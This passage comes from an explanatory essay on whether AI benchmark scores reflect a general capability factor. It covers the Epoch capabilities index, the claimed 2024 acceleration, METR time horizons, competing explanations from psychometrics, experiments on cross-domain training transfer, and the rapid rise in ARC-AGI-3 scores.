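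In the Epoch index, the logistic curve determines the size of the gaps between scores. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give different gaps, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve).

Benchmark results can't determine whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially, because the answer depends on the scale chosen. Suppose an analyst replaces every capability C with K = e^C, so that capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. If the analyst also replaces C with ln K in the formula that predicts scores, every predicted score stays the same, but linear growth in C is exponential growth in K. K is also a meaningful scale, since for a benchmark with a slope of 1 it is proportional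 to the odds of a correct answer.

Epoch AI agrees that individual values have no meaning by themselves. But it also describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Lewis objects that this linearity comes from the choice of curve, not from anything about AI.

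Ho and colleagues ran into this problem. On their scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the data on older models may be too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, which is that there was no reason to expect the scale to match people's impressions.

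The unit objection is very strong against a claim that progress is gradually speeding up, because a change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve. It is weaker against a claim that progress sped up suddenly. If progress doubles in speed on a particular day, any smooth change of scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the ratio is still 2. In practice, though, analysts have only a few record-setting models a year, so they have to compare average slopes over long periods, and those averages depend on the scale.

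### The acceleration of 2024

The best-known claim about capability trends is that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' capabilities over time. The fitted slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They had chosen a factor of 2 as their threshold for detecting an acceleration, so the increase fell just short.

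They also ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using it to find possible accelerations to investigate further, not to prove that one occurred.

Epoch AI later described the change as a rise from about 8 index points a year to about 15, and cautioned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that growth in the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40% in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

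Lewis thinks the Epoch index and METR's measure may share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration. The acceleration in the Epoch index coincided with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which arrived at about the same time, are particularly good at such tasks. METR's tasks also come from different sources. The easiest quarter are very short software actions and most of the rest are longer projects, and the trend bends roughly where the short actions end and the longer projects begin.

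Lewis offers some evidence for this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. Epoch AI also tested two other measures. A set of mathematics benchmarks showed the acceleration, but WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, did not. Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive, because steeper slopes are not a problem if the fit estimates them correctly, and one benchmark can miss a real change.

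In the nine-test example, switching entirely from non-coding tests to coding tests would raise the trend by only half, from 0.8 to 1.2 a year. The same switch would double the trend only if the coding factor grew by 2 a year while g grew by 1. This suggests that a changing mix of tests could explain part of the 2024 acceleration, but could explain all of it only if gains on the specific factors were very large.

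Capability can rise faster over time without compute becoming more effective. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, and found that ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units. Their central estimate is that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant, more than half of the total trend of 0.55. Better training methods and data would account for that part. The plausible range is wide, at 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, because each family had only four models.

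### Epoch's latest figures

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. This time Epoch AI grouped the models by type instead of date and left out those from before 2023. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, so the figures suggest a sudden jump as well as faster growth afterwards.

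This is evidence that general capability, in the everyday sense of average performance across many benchmarks, has risen faster, but not that g in particular has.

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending the September trend line to the model's release date gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval that extends up to 174. One result at the edge of the interval is only weak evidence of another acceleration.

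The scale may also have shifted slightly between the two dates. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon reported that the new version depends on how perfect scores are handled. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score corresponds to no finite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% implies a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 6.9. Scores on other benchmarks limit the effect on the index, but the choice matters most for the strongest models.

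Epoch AI also publishes indices for separate domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. The order of the two models depends on the domain, so these scores support a domain-specific claim.

The domain indices are less useful for trends. Epoch AI scales each of them to the overall index, so a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 170 overall. The domain indices can show that Astra is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests. But if every developer's models improved faster in coding than in mathematics, the expected coding scores would rise too, and the indices might not show the difference.

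### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a claim that they double every few months is about those domains. Lewis notes that METR has repeatedly warned against applying the figures to other work. Lewis also reports similar curves in many other domains, though measured less rigorously. Similar curves would be evidence of a general factor only if models with long horizons in one domain also tended to have long horizons in the others.

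METR's horizons seem to reflect more than software skills. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict the logarithm of these horizons and got an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of this agreement is expected because both measures rise with release date. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

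## Why scores rise together: explanations and training experiments

A general factor summarises correlations without explaining them, and very different causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists have argued about the cause for more than a century. For AI, the cause matters in practice because different explanations imply different effects on a model's coding ability when its developer works only on mathematics.

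### Four ways to get a general factor

Spearman proposed that test scores rise together because people use one mental ability in every task. If the same were true of an AI model, one ability would help with law, coding and algebra, and strengthening it would raise all three scores.

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities, and each test score is the sum of the 64 that the test uses. If each test's abilities are chosen at random, any two tests will share about 41 of them (64% of 64), and their scores will correlate at about 41/64 = 0.64. A factor analysis will then find a general factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This factor is only the sum of the 100 small abilities. A test that uses 64 of them correlates with that sum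 at 64/√(64 × 100) = 0.8, which matches the loading.

Thomson's account can produce specific factors too. If tests in the same domain share 51 of their 64 abilities and tests in different domains share 41, the correlations are 0.80 within domains and 0.64 across them, as in the nine-test example. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether the scores come from 100 small abilities or from one general ability and three specific ones.

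In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but each one helps the others grow. In the simplest version, an ability's final level is its own natural limit plus a fraction of the other abilities' final levels. With two abilities, unrelated limits and a fraction of 0.3, the final levels correlate at 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. Something similar could happen while an AI model trains, for instance if better reading lets it learn more from every later text.

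The cause could also lie outside the abilities themselves. A developer with a large budget can train a bigger model on more text and also pay for better data in mathematics, coding and law. Its models will do better in all three, even if the skills are unrelated. Model size can't be the only such cause, since tasks still correlated at 0.48 on average after Kearns removed its effect. But leaderboards don't record budgets or data quality, so nobody can remove their effects in the same way.

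An outside cause doesn't rule out the other explanations. For example, a larger training run might raise every score by strengthening one general ability or many small ones.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes the dispute in terms of the work developers have to do. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models can have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Scores still rise together in a contingent world because customers want all the abilities and developers work on all of them.

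The deep world matches Spearman's account. In the contingent world, a common outside cause makes scores rise together. Thomson's account and mutualism fall between these two, because under either, work on one domain would partly help the others.

AI history has examples that resemble both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models mostly learned to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

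Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. It bases this partly on the "Claudiness" component, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, but concedes that training in these environments might generalise very well. The spending is evidence that developers expect to need this data, but it doesn't measure how much capability their models would lose without it.

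The deep and contingent worlds would differ most if a developer stopped training in one domain. Suppose it stops training on coding while g keeps rising by 1 a year. In a deep world, coding scores with a general loading of 0.8 still rise by 0.8 standard deviations a year. In a contingent world, they stay flat, or fall if new training overwrites old skills. On Thomson's account, the result falls in between. If the developer keeps improving only the 64 abilities behind a mathematics test, 41 of the 64 abilities behind a coding test also improve, so coding scores keep rising at about 64% of their old pace.

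In a contingent world, broad progress would depend on investment in each domain. Epoch AI writes that "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Broad progress could still continue for a long time, and Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to covering everything with training data.

### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can rule out outside causes by training one model further in one domain and testing it in others. Its size, developer and original training text stay the same, so any gain in the other domains must come from the new training.

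In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate worked examples, here correct solutions from a larger model.

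The table shows the scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
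| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every other score, which is hard to explain if each ability needs completely separate work. But the gains were very uneven, with programming rising by 11 points, medicine by 3, and instruction following barely at all. The small gain in instruction following fits the leaderboard analysis, in which IFEval had the most reliable specific factor.

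The copy that learned by imitation became almost as good at mathematics but lost 8 points in programming and 27 in instruction following. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as on how the abilities are related. If most developers switched from one method to the other, the correlation between mathematics and programming across models could change without any change in the subjects themselves.

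The largest gain in the table is in planning, which both methods raised by more than 50 points, more than either raised any mathematics score. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have improved planning ability more than mathematical ability. The raw model could probably already do many of the planning tasks but failed to give its answers in a usable form.

### Training on other domains

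The same problem affects studies that train on several domains in turn. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows the gain on each test in percentage points.

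| Training domain | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model was trained on, while logic and puzzle scores each rose greatly only when the model was trained on that kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training could bring out that ability.

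Some of the science gains aren't evidence that the model got better at science. It started at about 10% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. It reached 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below chance.

The mathematics gains are also doubtful evidence of transfer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models improved at reasoning even when the rewards were random or wrong. The effect was often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, a rise after logic training doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from logic.

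Cheng and colleagues tried to get past this early phase by training until scores stopped rising. They used 3,000 problems from each of six domains and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The pattern was much the same. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved with training in other domains, whereas scores in logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables improved mostly with training in the same domain. Training in other domains raised scores more on easier tests such as MATH500 than on harder ones such as AIME 2024, and had almost no effect on the hardest.

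Harder practice in one domain can reduce transfer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on the HumanEval programming problems when trained on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture. Both kinds of training were in mathematics, so a single ability that training can only raise doesn't explain the result.

The order of training also affects scores. In Yang and colleagues' study, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. Both orders used the same data, so correlations among finished models partly depend on the order in which developers train them on each subject.

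Training on several domains together often works better than training on one. Yang and colleagues' model scored 95.4% in logic after mixed training on mathematics, science and logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixture of all six domains usually matched or beat single-domain training. Mutualism would predict this benefit, but the mixed runs also used more training problems in total, which might explain it.

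Two other studies report transfer between subjects that aren't obviously related. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on games improved by 21.8% in algebra, although it did poorly at the games. The paper suggests that skill at satisfying several constraints carried over. But the model had learned little game skill that could carry over, so a general habit such as working in steps seems at least as likely to explain the gain.

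*Gym-V* (2026), which uses visual tasks, found that training on logic raised "cognition" scores by 11.0 points, while training on cognition raised logic scores by only 5.8. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a hierarchy in which some skills are prerequisites for others, but the cognition test may just be easier to improve on. More tellingly, geometry training lowered some other scores because the strategy that worked in geometry was wrong for those tasks.

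### Agentic coding

Most of these experiments started from small or raw models, which have a lot to gain from learning to reason at length and answer in the right format. Frontier models have already had that training, so they may show much less transfer.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is more relevant to them because it began with Kimi K2.7 Code, already a capable coding model. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks, and its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks they tested. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training data, so leaked questions probably don't explain those gains.

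The model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the paper concludes that what transferred was "a way of finishing work". In Thomson's terms, this would be a small ability that many agentic tests draw on. It could produce a factor for agentic tasks without making a model better at chemistry, for example. The experiment can't show how far the habit extends, because the benchmarks cover work similar to the training tasks. One of the less similar benchmarks, SWE-Marathon, involves software projects that take several hours. The model completed 1 of its 20 tasks before the training and 5 afterward, a difference that could be luck.

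### ARC-AGI-3 as an unusual benchmark

Epoch AI proposes a different test, which checks whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't been trained for correlate with general capability. It sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what data models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for those models. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which makes models look less general than they are.

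ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games, and the official scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

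The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio of a good human player's move count to the model's. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Official runs stop at about five times the human's move count, so a model that used that many moves to finish every level would still score about 4%. In March 2026 four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they left most levels unfinished.

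These results seem to favour the contingent view, since the same models did well on many standard benchmarks. But Epoch AI's test requires a correlation, and four scores this close to zero can't show whether models with a higher g play better. The foundation also designs its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so they aren't a random sample of unusual tasks.

Scores then rose quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues give the best verified result in July as 7.78%, for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

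In a deep world, this should happen when general ability passes the level that the games require. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. It also used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Working out unfamiliar rules is useful in many tasks, and a developer could have improved this skill without training on games.

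Under the contingent explanation, in which scores rise together because of what developers choose to train for, developers saw the low scores in March and trained for this kind of game. Keeping the scored games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and believes something like it happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data, but doesn't show whether Google included it on purpose.

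Calculating the correlation between ARC-AGI-3 and other benchmark scores now wouldn't show whether one ability had improved or developers had added games to the many things they train models to do. The newest models score highest on ARC-AGI-3 and on most other benchmarks, and either explanation would produce that pattern.

Part of the rise also came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model, by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them. Designers of such methods can study the public games, so the 95% may overstate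 how well this one works on new games. Even so, a low score on the standard setup doesn't prove that a model lacks the underlying ability.

We lack information about what the models trained on. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra's results impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how the system works or how robust its ability is. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, discloses more about a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system uses an open Qwen model and learns each game only by keeping notes and scripts as it plays, with no training on the test games. But one of the selected submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning, and the original Qwen model could have been trained on similar games.

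A developer could run the decisive experiment by training two copies of a frontier model identically, except that only one practises on grid games. If both did equally well on the private games with the same setup, the skill must have come from training in other domains. If the copy without practice stayed near the March 2026 scores, the improvement would have required separate training on grid games.
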